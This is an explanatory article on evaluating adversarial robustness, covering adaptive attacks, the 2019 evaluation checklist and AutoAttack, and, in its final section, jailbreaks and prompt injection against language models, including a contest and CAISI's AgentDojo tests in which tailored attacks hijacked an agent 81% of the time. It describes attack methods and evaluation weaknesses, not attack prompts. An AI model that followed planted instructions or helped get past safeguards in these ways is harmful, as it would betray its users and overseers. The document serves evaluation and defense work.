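# Compliance with adaptive-attack evaluation checklists as process evidence in assurance arguments

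## What does a robustness evaluation show, and what is process evidence?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when somebody alters its inputs to make it fail. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which assign pictures to categories, but since the spread of chatbots it also concerns the safeguards that keep language models from helping with harmful requests. Researchers call any technique for improving robustness a defense, and they test a defense by attacking it and reporting how often it holds. These reports have been wrong so often that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) published a checklist for attacking one's own defense properly, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. A developer who has worked through such a checklist will want to cite this as a reason to believe the result. The strength of that reason depends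 on what the result could establish without the checklist.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a change people can hardly see could make a network mislabel a picture. They found the change by searching for whatever most increased the network's error, and the same change could fool a second network trained on different pictures. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

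*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard illustration. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then shifted each of the image's values up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

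They explain that tiny changes add up. Suppose a very simple model multiplies each of its *n* input values by a weight and sums the results. Shifting every value by ε in the direction that raises the sum increases it by ε times *n* times the average size of a weight. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so with ε at 0.007 the sum grows by about a thousand times the average size of a weight, though no single value has visibly changed. Random noise of the same size does far less damage because its ups and downs mostly cancel.

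Anyone who says that a classifier withstands such changes has to specify a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities under which the defense should hold. The goal may be any wrong label or one particular wrong label. Researchers usually assume a "white-box" attacker, who knows the network's design and all its weights. The attacker's capability is usually defined by a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest distance allowed between the original image and the altered one. Under the most common measure of distance, no single pixel value may change by more than ε. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, a common budget is 8 brightness levels out of 255.

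Real attackers don't keep to such budgets. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the budgets make robustness a well-defined quantity, and that a classifier that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

### Robust accuracy, and why attacks only bound it

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. In the strict sense the attack is the worst one the threat model allows. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the idea precise as an expected worst-case loss, which in the notation of the 2019 checklist is

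$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\;\max_{x' :\, D(x,x') \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x'),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, *f* the classifier, and *D* the distance between the original and the altered image *x′*. The loss *L* grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. For each image, the formula takes the highest loss that any altered version within the budget can cause, then averages these losses over all images. If *L* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the result is the share of images an ideal attacker could make the classifier mislabel, and robust accuracy is one minus that share.

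Averaging over images is easy, since a sample of about a thousand gives a good estimate. Finding the maximum over the allowed changes to each image is hard. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and if each can move up or down by at most 8 levels, it can take up to 17 settings, so the number of candidate images can have nearly 3,800 digits. Random sampling does not help much. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a system that fails once in a billion random trials has a more than 99.9% chance of passing a million trials without a failure.

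In general, a clever algorithm probably can't replace the brute search. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a program for proving facts about neural networks, contains a proof that verifying even simple properties of them is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Verification programs have improved a great deal since, and eight teams entered the 2025 round of their yearly competition. But Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, still describe the problem as open. For each question, a verifier may return a proof, a counterexample, or nothing before time runs out. The proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy, but only for the images the verifier checked.

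Attacks supply the ceiling. When an attack succeeds on an image, the matter is closed, because the altered image exists and anybody can run the classifier on it. When an attack fails, there are two possible reasons: either no adversarial example lies within the budget, or one does and the attack missed it. So for any set of test images,

measured robust accuracy = true robust accuracy + share of images where the attack missed an existing adversarial example.

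The second term can't be negative, so a measurement with real attacks is an upper bound on the true value. An evaluation measures only the sum, so it can't show how much each term contributes. Suppose an attack causes errors on 25 of 100 images, and the developer reports 75%. That result could come from a strong defense under a thorough attack, or from a worthless defense under an attack that succeeded on only a quarter of the images where errors were possible.

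*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) calls the gap between a model's true and measured risk its "obscurity" to an attacker, and shows how large that gap can get. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8 levels, PixelDefend, a defense that cleans up each image before classifying it, kept 75% accuracy under the kind of attack its developers had used. Adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples, kept 47% under the same conditions. A stronger attack in the same paper brought PixelDefend below 10%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used a different technique at practically the same budget and measured 9% for PixelDefend and 47% for adversarial training, reversing the ranking found with the weaker attack.

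Tests of language models usually report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its goal. The measured rate is a lower bound on what a capable attacker could achieve, and a better attacker may succeed much more often.

### How an attack searches, and what makes it adaptive

The most common attack on image classifiers is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It relies on the gradient, which lists, for each value in the image, how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. An attacker with full access to the network can compute the gradient by running the network about once forward and once backward.

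1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Push back to the edge of the budget any value that has strayed outside it (the "projection").
5. Repeat from step 2, perhaps a hundred or a thousand times, then start again from other random points and keep any image that the classifier gets wrong.

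Suppose a value starts at 100, with a budget of 8 and steps of 2. If the gradient keeps pointing upward, the value reaches 108 after four steps and stays there.

PGD uses only local gradients, so it may stop at a local maximum of the loss that isn't the highest. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. They added that the experiment could not rule out rare, isolated points of much higher loss. The result is decent evidence for the networks they studied, but it is little evidence about a defense that changes the shape of the loss surface.

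Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a CIFAR-10 classifier whose raw scores were so large that the computer rounded almost every entry of the gradient to zero. PGD therefore accomplished little. When they divided all the scores by a constant, which does not change any of the classifier's decisions, PGD gave a much more accurate picture of how weak the classifier was. This is an example of gradient masking, a property of a defense that makes gradient-based attacks fail although successful attack inputs still exist.

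An adaptive attack is designed against the specific defense under test by someone who knows how that defense works. The assumption that the attacker knows this comes from cryptography, where designers have long assumed that the enemy will learn the method and that only a small, replaceable key can stay secret. Even a very good off-the-shelf attack isn't adaptive, because its makers tuned it against older defenses.

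Suppose a developer puts a cleaning step with no usable gradient in front of a classifier, so standard PGD stalls. An attacker who has read the description knows that cleaning barely changes the image, since otherwise the classifier would get ordinary pictures wrong. Athalye and colleagues exploited this by running the image forward through the complete defense but computing the gradient as if the cleaning step left the image unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly off at each iteration, but over many iterations it is good enough to find adversarial examples.

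The trick took some thought about one type of defense, and it would be useless against a defense with a different weakness. There is also no point at which an attack becomes adaptive enough. Someone who changes one PGD setting after reading the paper has, in a sense, adapted the attack.

### From a measurement to an argument

Engineers who have to justify a system to a regulator or a customer often write an assurance argument, also called a safety or security case, which is a structured argument that links a claim about the system to evidence. For example, a developer might claim that a classifier resists perturbations up to size ε. To make this testable, the developer commits to at least 45% robust accuracy on photographs like those in CIFAR-10 against a white-box attacker with a budget of 8 levels. The developer then runs PGD on a large test set and measures 47%.

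The 47% is direct evidence, meaning evidence about the system itself. It does not support the claim on its own, because it is an upper bound and the claim sets a lower bound. Leaving aside sampling error from the finite test set, the claim follows only if the attack missed an existing adversarial example on at most 2 of every 100 images. So the developer adds facts about the evaluation. The people who designed the attack knew how the defense worked, and they attacked the complete system, including every step that processes the image before classification. Doubling the number of PGD steps left the figure at 47%, and an attack that used no gradients succeeded less often than PGD did. These facts are process evidence, meaning evidence about how the direct evidence was produced, offered as a reason to trust it.

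The distinction between the two kinds of evidence is not sharp. The doubling test is itself an experiment on the classifier, but it counts as process evidence because the argument uses it to support the reliability of the 47% figure. A classifier with a true robust accuracy of 5% could pass the same test if PGD had got stuck early. Carlini and colleagues similarly describe some of their recommended tests as "additional evidence that the evaluation was performed correctly".

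A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a claim or the evidence for it. "The defense masks its gradients, so PGD stalled" is a defeater for the 47% figure because it removes the reason to think the classifier is robust, without showing that it isn't. "Another team has found adversarial examples, within the budget, for 30 more images in every 100" refutes the claim directly. Process evidence mostly addresses doubts about the search. If gradients were masked, we would expect the gradient-free attack to beat PGD. It didn't, which makes masking less likely, though gradient-free attacks can also miss adversarial examples, and the result doesn't address doubts that nobody has thought of. Uesato and colleagues' general test for any evaluation is whether it would have detected adversarial examples if the model had them.

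An evaluation is overturned when a later attack within the same threat model shows that robustness is substantially lower than reported. PixelDefend's fall from 75% to 9% is a clear case, whereas a fall of 2 points would be an ordinary tightening of the bound. If a developer promises robustness up to a certain budget under one measure of distance, adversarial examples under another measure may be worth knowing about, but they don't refute the promise. Athalye and colleagues point out that, within the threat model, a critic needs only one attack that works, while the developer has to show that none can.

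Developers can follow a good evaluation procedure and still report a robustness figure that is much too high. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, picked thirteen defenses from leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one, though nearly all had originally been evaluated with adaptive attacks. They chose the defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate how often this happens in general. But most of those developers had followed a respectable procedure while their attacks missed a large share of the adversarial examples that existed, and no table of results gives the size of that share. If reported accuracy cannot show that the attack was strong enough, can a record of how the attack was run do so?

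## What does the 2019 evaluation checklist ask for, and what is each item meant to catch?

The 2019 checklist is essentially a list of mistakes that researchers have made when attacking their own defenses. It started as conference advice. The obfuscated-gradients paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner won a best-paper award in 2018, which earned a second talk at the conference, and Nicholas Carlini used that talk to explain how to evaluate a defense. He put the advice on his website as *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018), and has since added a notice that it is out of date and that readers should use the 2019 paper.

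The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues has 25 items in three tiers, most with several specific points underneath. The nine "common severe flaws" apply to nearly every evaluation, and a mistake in any of them probably invalidates the robustness claim. The nine "common pitfalls" are important where they apply, but some are irrelevant to large categories of defenses. The seven "special-case pitfalls" apply to even fewer evaluations. Carlini and colleagues included each item because they knew of several broken evaluations in which it would have revealed the flaw.

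### The threat model and the complete defense

The first item in the severe tier, after a warning to keep thinking, is the threat model. Developers should state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, justify the perturbation budget, and assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. Without such a statement, critics either can't refute the robustness claim or can refute it trivially, for example by replacing the entire image.

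A defense may still keep a small secret, if its developers can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each input qualify, provided the attacker knows their distribution. A fixed list of random numbers added to every output doesn't qualify, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. The threat model also shouldn't specify the attacker's method. Almost any real attacker who can run 100 steps of gradient descent can also run 1,000, so a defense that holds only against 100 steps is of little use.

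The checklist next requires adaptive attacks with access to the full defense, from the raw input to the final decision. This item is meant to catch evaluations that test an attacker who doesn't know the defense exists. Suppose a defense consists of a classifier and a detector that rejects suspicious images. A developer could make adversarial examples for the classifier alone, count how many the detector rejects, and get a very high rejection rate. A real attacker would search for images that fool both parts at once, using a loss function that also rewards getting past the detector. Carlini and Wagner once tested attackers who were unaware of the defense, but only to show that some defenses failed even then. They now regret not having made this explicit, and they discourage citing their paper to support such tests.

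The checklist also asks developers to report clean accuracy, the share of ordinary images that the defended model gets right, because a defense can look robust while making the model useless. For example, a detector that rejected every image would let no attacks through. For defenses that reject inputs, the checklist therefore asks for a curve showing how much clean accuracy falls as the rejection threshold tightens.

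### Checks with a known right answer

The "basic sanity tests" check relations that must hold for any competent attack, even though nobody knows a new defense's true robust accuracy. A violation means something is wrong with the attack, but an attack can pass every test and still be weak.

An attack that takes many steps should do better than an attack that takes one. If the multi-step attack does worse, it probably contains an error. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss at each step to see whether the attack is making progress, and trying a smaller step size if it isn't.

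Attack success should also rise with the perturbation budget. An image within 4 brightness levels of the original is also within 8, so every success at the smaller budget counts at the larger one. If measured success falls as the budget grows, the attack is missing adversarial examples that it found at a smaller budget.

The most instructive test has an answer that anyone can work out. Put every pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1 and let the attacker change each value by up to 0.5. The checklist's authors note that no classifier can then beat random guessing, because the attacker can turn any image into solid grey. The argument in full is:

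1. Let the original image have values *x*₁, *x*₂, … , each between 0 and 1, and let the attacker set all of them to 0.5.
2. No value has moved by more than 0.5, since |*xᵢ* − 0.5| ≤ 0.5 whenever *xᵢ* lies between 0 and 1. The grey image is therefore within the budget for every image in the test set.
3. The classifier sees the same grey image each time, so it gives the same label each time. Call this label *c*.
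4. It is right only about images whose correct label is *c*. With ten equally common categories, as in CIFAR-10, that is one image in ten.

Adding randomness doesn't help. If the classifier labels the grey image "cat" with some probability, "dog" with another, and so on, its expected accuracy is one tenth of the sum of those probabilities. They sum to 1, so its expected accuracy is still 10%. This is an upper limit, since other images within the budget may fool the classifier on the remaining tenth.

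Suppose a paper reports 35% accuracy at this budget. The true accuracy is at most 10%, so the attack missed an existing adversarial example on at least 25 of every 100 images. This is one of the few settings in which a reader can quantify an attack's misses without running experiments.

If an attacker may change each pixel value, scaled from 0 to 1, by a full 1, they can turn any image into any other, and accuracy must drop to zero unless the classifier gives every image the same label. The checklist therefore asks for a plot of attack success against perturbation budget, extended until success reaches 100%. The developer's claim usually concerns a much smaller budget, such as 8 levels out of 255, where this argument doesn't apply. An attack that succeeds at very large budgets may still miss most of the adversarial examples at 8 levels.

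### Whether the search has finished

A convergence check confirms that more attack steps or restarts no longer raise the success rate. Developers should plot success against the number of steps for at least a few inputs, continue until the curve flattens, then double the number of steps and confirm that success doesn't rise. This catches attacks that the developer stopped too early.

The number of steps an attack needs varies widely. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8 levels, white-box attacks generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps. Attacks that cannot see the gradient may need over 100,000 queries, and even gradient descent has taken a million steps in some cases. Starting points also matter, and the paper cites earlier work in which at least ten random ones proved effective.

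An evaluation can easily pass this check for the wrong reason. On the classifier with enormous scores described in the previous section, PGD accomplishes little and would still accomplish little with twice as many steps. Croce and Hein found a subtler version of the problem, in which the loss under a fixed step size tends to level off after a few steps, often below what a better-managed search of the same length achieves. They conclude that judging an attack by its number of steps is misleading.

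### Attacks that ought to lose

A white-box attacker can do everything a less informed attacker can, so white-box attacks should succeed at least as often as any others. The checklist includes several comparisons based on this principle.

One comparison is with gradient-free attacks, which use only the model's answers to queries. Some of them need the model's confidence scores, while "hard-label" attacks need only the final label. If a gradient-free attack beats PGD, the defense is probably masking its gradients, and the developer should look at the individual images where only the gradient-free attack succeeded. In Croce and Hein's experiments, the classifier with enormous scores kept 80% accuracy against a version of PGD using the standard loss, but only 48% against Square Attack, a gradient-free method that tries random changes and keeps the ones that help. The doubling test would probably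 miss this weakness.

Another comparison uses transfer attacks, in which the developer builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the defended one. These attacks don't use the defended model's gradients, so masking the gradients gives no protection against them. Carlini and colleagues advise making the substitute as similar as possible to the defended model, for example by training the same network on the same data without the defense.

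Random noise should be the weakest attack. To check this, the developer tries at least 10,000 random changes of the permitted size on each image. If any succeed where the real attack failed, the real attack needs to be improved.

These comparisons can miss a failed attack when the other attack fails too. Carlini and colleagues note that defenses with random components defeated the gradient-free attacks of 2019. An evaluation of such a defense may show the gradient-based attack slightly ahead, as expected, even though both attacks are weak.

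### Randomness, missing gradients and controls

If a defense makes random choices each time it runs, the gradient changes from run to run, and an attacker who follows the gradient from a single run will step in inconsistent directions. The remedy is to average the gradient over many runs. To check that the averaging is done properly, the checklist has the developer fix the random choices to a single value and attack the defense. If the attack still fails, the problem lies in the attack, not the randomness. Once it succeeds, the developer can restore the randomness gradually and check that the success rate starts to fall.

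Some defenses contain a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding pixel values. Developers should explain why they needed the step and try to approximate its gradient, as in the earlier cleaning-step example. They should also confirm that the attack succeeds on an otherwise undefended model with the same step.

This last test is a kind of experimental control, and the checklist includes others. Ablation means removing parts of the defense and attacking what remains. A defense often comes with changes not intended as protection, such as an adjustment that restores accuracy on ordinary images. If a model with only those changes still looks robust, they are probably interfering with the attack. Anyone who invents a new attack should also first try it on defenses already known to be broken, or on a model built to be weak. If the attack can't break those, its failure against a new defense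 is not evidence that the defense works.

The advice about checking attacks remains relevant. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) complain that many assessments of attacks still rely on unverified implementations, mismatched models and uneven computing budgets.

### Reporting, and what an outsider can verify

Developers should combine their attacks image by image. Let *f*(*a*(*x*)) be 1 if the classifier is still right after attack *a* has altered image *x*, and 0 if it is wrong. The figure to report is

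$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\;\min_{a}\; f(a(x)) \qquad\text{and not}\qquad \min_{a}\;\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\; f(a(x))$$

The formula on the left counts an image as robust only if it survives every attack, while the one on the right gives the accuracy under the single best attack. If one attack fools the classifier on images 1 to 30 out of 100 and another fools it on images 31 to 60, accuracy is 70% under each attack alone, but the classifier withstands both on only 40 images.

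The checklist also asks developers to report their attack settings in full and to release their source code and trained model. Athalye and his co-authors spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses they reviewed in 2018 as attacking them. Ideally, the release includes the model the developers tested and a one-line command that runs the complete defense on a given input.

Some items are much easier for an outsider to verify than others. The table sorts the main ones by what a verifier would need.

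| Readable from the paper | Needs the code and trained model | Needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A stated threat model | Attacks that reach the full defense, end to end | Whether the threat model is realistic and the budget sensible |
| Clean accuracy | No further success after doubling the steps | Whether the attack is the strongest one for this defense |
| Success rising with the budget, up to 100% | Success once the randomness is fixed | Whether the attacks differ enough from one another |
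| Many-step attacks ahead of single-step ones | Success on the model without its defense | Whether the substitute model is similar enough |
| Attack settings and a link to the code | Gradient-free attacks behind, image by image | Whether an item applies at all |

The boundaries between the columns are not firm. A developer can report the result of a doubling test, and a reader can accept it on trust, but only someone with the code can check whether the test attacked the whole defense. The most important requirement, a strong adaptive attack, is in the right-hand column, and rerunning the evaluation cannot completely settle whether it was met.

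### The limits its authors set

Carlini and colleagues strongly warn against treating the list as a standard. They call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They write that some completely ineffective defenses probably satisfy every recommendation. Some of the strongest defenses of the time, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, did not meet every item. The first item is an instruction not to follow the list mindlessly, and they tell readers not to use the list directly to decide whether somebody else's evaluation was sufficient. An assurance argument that cited compliance would be doing something close to that. The list has the narrower stated purpose of helping developers and reviewers notice common flaws.

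The checklist covers the most common flaws as of 18 February 2019. Its authors expected other flaws to become more common later and promised periodic updates. The version in their public repository is somewhat longer than the February text. It adds sufficient steps and random restarts to the severe tier, and recommends tracking the loss as well as the success rate, because the loss may still be rising when the success rate seems to have levelled off. It also rejects limits on the attacker's computing power unless a formal argument shows that an attack must require a lot of computation. These additions refine the existing advice. The changelog has only two entries, the first release and an explanation two days later of the order of the authors' names, so the promised updates on new flaws don't seem to have appeared.

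*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* argues that even if every defense passed every test, independent researchers should still attack those defenses again. It reports only one paper doing this for every ten that proposed a defense.

### What the 2020 guidance added

By 2020, developers had taken up much of this advice. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses evaluated with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and then to nearly all. They re-evaluated thirteen defenses, all with source code available publicly or on request, and broke every one without new attack techniques. They concluded that the remaining problem was method. Evaluators knew they should adapt their attacks but often reused one adapted to an older defense.

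So the 2020 paper describes how to think of the attack. For each defense, its authors read the paper and the code, wrote down hypotheses about why the defense might fail, tested them, and revised the attack in light of what they learned. Their general rule is to keep attacks simple, since it is easier to work out why a simple one failed. Six more specific themes recur:

1. Attack the full defense, or something very close to it, and leave out extra terms in the loss unless they are necessary.
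2. Find the one or two components that the defense really depends on and aim at those.
3. Change the objective if that makes the search easier. For example, pick a real picture from another category and look for a small change that makes the network's internal representation of the image match that picture's.
4. Use a loss function that is consistent, meaning that a higher loss really does bring the attacker closer to success.
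5. Try different ways of optimizing the loss, including gradient-free ones when gradients are poor.
6. If the defense includes adversarial training, train against a strong adaptive attack, because a model trained on weak attacks won't resist better ones.

The fourth theme is that maximizing an attack's loss may not produce a misclassification. The 2019 list addresses this only with a brief point about changing the loss function as appropriate. The standard loss depends only on the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. One altered image might leave the correct label at 40% and spread the rest evenly over nine other labels, about 7% each, so the classifier is still right. Another might leave the correct label at 45% but give 50% to a single wrong label, so the classifier is wrong. The loss is higher for the first image, so a perfect search would choose it, even though only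 the second fools the classifier. The search would also pass the doubling test, because it has converged, though on an image that the classifier still labels correctly.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the specific defense. Their evidence is that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses, and none of the six themes applies to more than seven. This is good evidence against relying on any one fixed attack, but weaker evidence that a computer couldn't choose among strategies. Programs that search through combinations of known attack components have since found stronger attacks on some defenses than the best fixed collection did, though inventing a new kind of attack is harder to automate. Either way, a checklist written in advance cannot determine whether someone has looked hard enough at a particular defense.

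### AutoAttack, a test with no settings to choose

Croce and Hein observed that even papers trying to follow the 2019 guidelines could end up with a poor evaluation, and they blamed the lack of a reliable procedure that didn't need tuning for each new defense. They proposed AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks that a developer can run without choosing any settings.

Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, which starts at twice the perturbation budget. At planned checkpoints (after steps 22, 41, 57 and so on in a 100-step run), they halve the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. After halving, they resume from the best image found so far.

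One version uses the standard loss. The other uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to withstand the trick of enormous scores:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{highest score of any wrong label} \;-\; \text{score of the correct label}}{\text{highest score overall} \;-\; \text{third-highest score overall}}$$

The loss uses the classifier's raw scores. If the correct label scores 10 and the next two score 7 and 4, the loss is (7 − 10)/(10 − 4), or −0.5. Multiplying every score by a thousand leaves it at −0.5, so inflated scores no longer affect the search. The loss becomes positive only when the classifier gives a wrong answer. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong labels in turn. On the classifier that kept 80% accuracy under the standard loss, this variant reduced accuracy to 41%.

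The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces an error, and the fourth is Square Attack. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds, which is the per-example reporting that the 2019 list recommends. Using different attacks matters because each one falls behind the best of the four on some model. In tests on 49 models without random components, the largest gap was 89 percentage points for PGD with the standard loss, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB, and 12 for PGD with the new loss.

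For all but one of those models, AutoAttack gave lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, without being adapted to the individual defenses. Croce and Hein still propose it as "the minimal test for any new defense", not as a substitute for adaptive attacks, and explicitly decline to call it the ultimate attack.

The k-winners-take-all defense shows why the qualification matters. It keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of a network, which scrambles the network's gradients. Its accuracy was 52% in the original evaluation. Under the four attacks run separately, accuracy was 40%, 32%, 79% and 20%, and under all four together it was 18.5%. An attack designed specifically for this defense reduced accuracy to 0%.

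AutoAttack also doesn't suit every defense. Attacking a defense that detects and rejects adversarial examples requires a loss that accounts for the detector. For randomized defenses, Croce and Hein had to average over 20 gradient computations and leave out FAB. A developer could also defeat AutoAttack by accident. If Square Attack and FAB already do badly on a model, adding a rounding step that blocks the gradient may disable both versions of PGD too, although an attacker who knows about the rounding can approximate its gradient.

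AutoAttack is useful for checking compliance because anyone with the trained model can rerun it and should get almost the same number. It covers the 2019 checklist's items on diverse attacks, gradient-free attacks and per-example reporting, though it includes no hard-label attack. It also leaves out the adaptive attack, which is in the checklist's severe tier.

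## What does guidance for language-model safeguards ask for, and who requires it?

Language-model developers worry mainly about two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives harmful help its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them instead of the user's. Developers defend against both with refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and limits on who gets access. They test these safeguards by attacking them, so a low attack success rate could mean that the safeguard was strong or that the attack was weak.

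Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that these problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the image problems were. Its four authors include Carlini, first author of the 2019 checklist, and Tramèr, first author of the 2020 study that broke thirteen defenses.

### What carries over from the image checklist

Much of the 2019 advice doesn't depend on images, so it also applies to language-model safeguards. A safeguard developer can still write down the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and should assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. The attack should target the complete system, which for a chatbot may include an input filter, the model, an output filter and a team that bans suspicious accounts. If a red team (people who attack a system on its owner's behalf) tests only the model, its result doesn't show how well the whole product resists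 attack.

Per-example reporting also carries over, with a harmful request counted as answered if any attack in the test got it answered. So does the use of a control, in which the developer can run the same requests on the same model with its safeguards switched off. If that model can't produce working instructions either, a low attack success rate reflects the model's lack of capability and is not evidence that the safeguards work.

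Clean accuracy is harder to apply to language models than to image classifiers, which have one task and one test set. People use language models for almost anything, so no single score can measure how much safeguards degrade a model for ordinary users.

### No budget to plot against

The perturbation budget doesn't carry over to language models. Image researchers needed one because the right answer depends on the picture. If an attacker swaps a photograph of a cat for one of a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is correct. A small budget ensures that the original label still applies. Instructions for building a weapon are harmful whatever prompt produced them, so Rando and colleagues see no meaningful limit to place on the prompt. Attackers may also be able to do more than before. If a company publishes a model's weights, an attacker can fine-tune the model by training it further on examples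 they choose. Someone who wants dangerous information doesn't mind if this makes the model worse at everything else.

Some successful attacks are also trivial. If a user types out harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the model produces harmful output, but the user learns nothing. Developers therefore have to decide which successes count, and Rando and colleagues find no universal standard for this.

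Without a budget, the 2019 checklist's plot of attack success against budget loses its horizontal axis, and the test with the solid grey image has no equivalent. The natural replacement is effort, counted in attempts, hours, money or skill. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% after a hundred attempts and over 99% after five hundred. Reporting a 1% attack success rate without saying how many attempts an attacker can make is about as incomplete as reporting robust accuracy without a budget.

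Researchers could limit the attacker artificially, for example by allowing only a fixed-length addition to the prompt. Rando and colleagues report that the field has largely avoided such limits in order to study realistic attackers. They would like more narrow, well-defined problems of this kind because researchers can measure progress on them. Such problems made sense for image classifiers too, since Carlini and colleagues listed defense against a real adversary as only one of three common reasons for studying robustness. A company that wants to show its chatbot is safe to release is mostly concerned with real adversaries, so an artificial limit would make robustness easier to measure but only against a less relevant attacker.

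### Weaker search and a fallible judge

PGD has no good equivalent for text, because there is nothing halfway between one word and the next. There is also no formula for harmfulness that an attack could maximize, so researchers optimize a stand-in, such as the probability that the reply begins by agreeing to help. Rando and colleagues describe the resulting search as close to random, and report that manual attacks are still better than automated ones at finding the worst failures.

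Automated attacks have since improved. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lists in its blog index (*Updates on AISI's work*) a February 2026 post about an automated technique that generates jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. For prompt injection, *Adaptive Attacks Expose Superficial Defenses and User-Underspecification Limits in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a cheap automated attacker, which revised its attempts against each defense, succeeded far more often than a benchmark's fixed attacks. These results show that automated attacks can break strong safeguards, but neither attack is a counterpart to AutoAttack that the field accepts as a minimum test.

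Scoring is also harder. It is easy to check whether an image classifier mislabelled a panda as a gibbon, but deciding whether a long reply would help a bomb-maker takes judgement, and Rando and colleagues note that people without expert knowledge struggle with it. Most evaluators use another language model as the judge. Many judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the content is harmless. Judges may also be open to attack. If a developer's output filter resembles the judge, both may miss the same harmful replies, so the filter scores almost perfectly while letting those replies through.

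With such errors, a measured attack success rate is a reliable lower bound only if people check the successes the judge flags. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attack attempts truly succeed. A judge that recognizes 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 3% of the failures will flag about 18 plus 29, or 47, so the measured rate is 4.7% when the true rate is 2%. A judge that misses the same attacks as the filter could instead flag almost none. Success is easier to verify for prompt injection, since a program can often check whether the model sent the forbidden email.

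Human attackers matter for language models in a way they never did for images, where automated attacks outperformed people. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a prompt-injection contest run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, and designed with UK AISI, its American counterpart and several leading developers. Contestants had to hijack an AI agent, a model that can act through software tools, without its user noticing. The 464 contestants made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and no model withstood them all. A record of such a test has to include who the attackers were and how long they worked, and an outsider can't rerun the test as they could an automated attack such as PGD.

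Companies offer many leading models only through an online interface, so the 2019 checklist's request for the code and trained model is unlikely to be met. They also update these models without notice, so a critic who fails to reproduce a result may be testing a different version.

### CAISI's before-and-after test

The clearest measurement of what tailoring an attack adds comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, released in January 2025, describes tests on AgentDojo, an open-source benchmark from ETH Zurich. AgentDojo gives an agent an ordinary job in one of four simulated settings (office work, travel, Slack messages and banking) and plants a malicious instruction in the data the agent reads. The hijack succeeds if the agent carries out that instruction.

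CAISI's agent ran on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that best resisted AgentDojo's standard attacks. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK institute developed new attacks for this model on a random subset of the office tasks, then tried them on held-back office tasks. The strongest standard attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. Because the red teamers used held-back tasks, it is unlikely that the new attacks worked only on the tasks used to develop them. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

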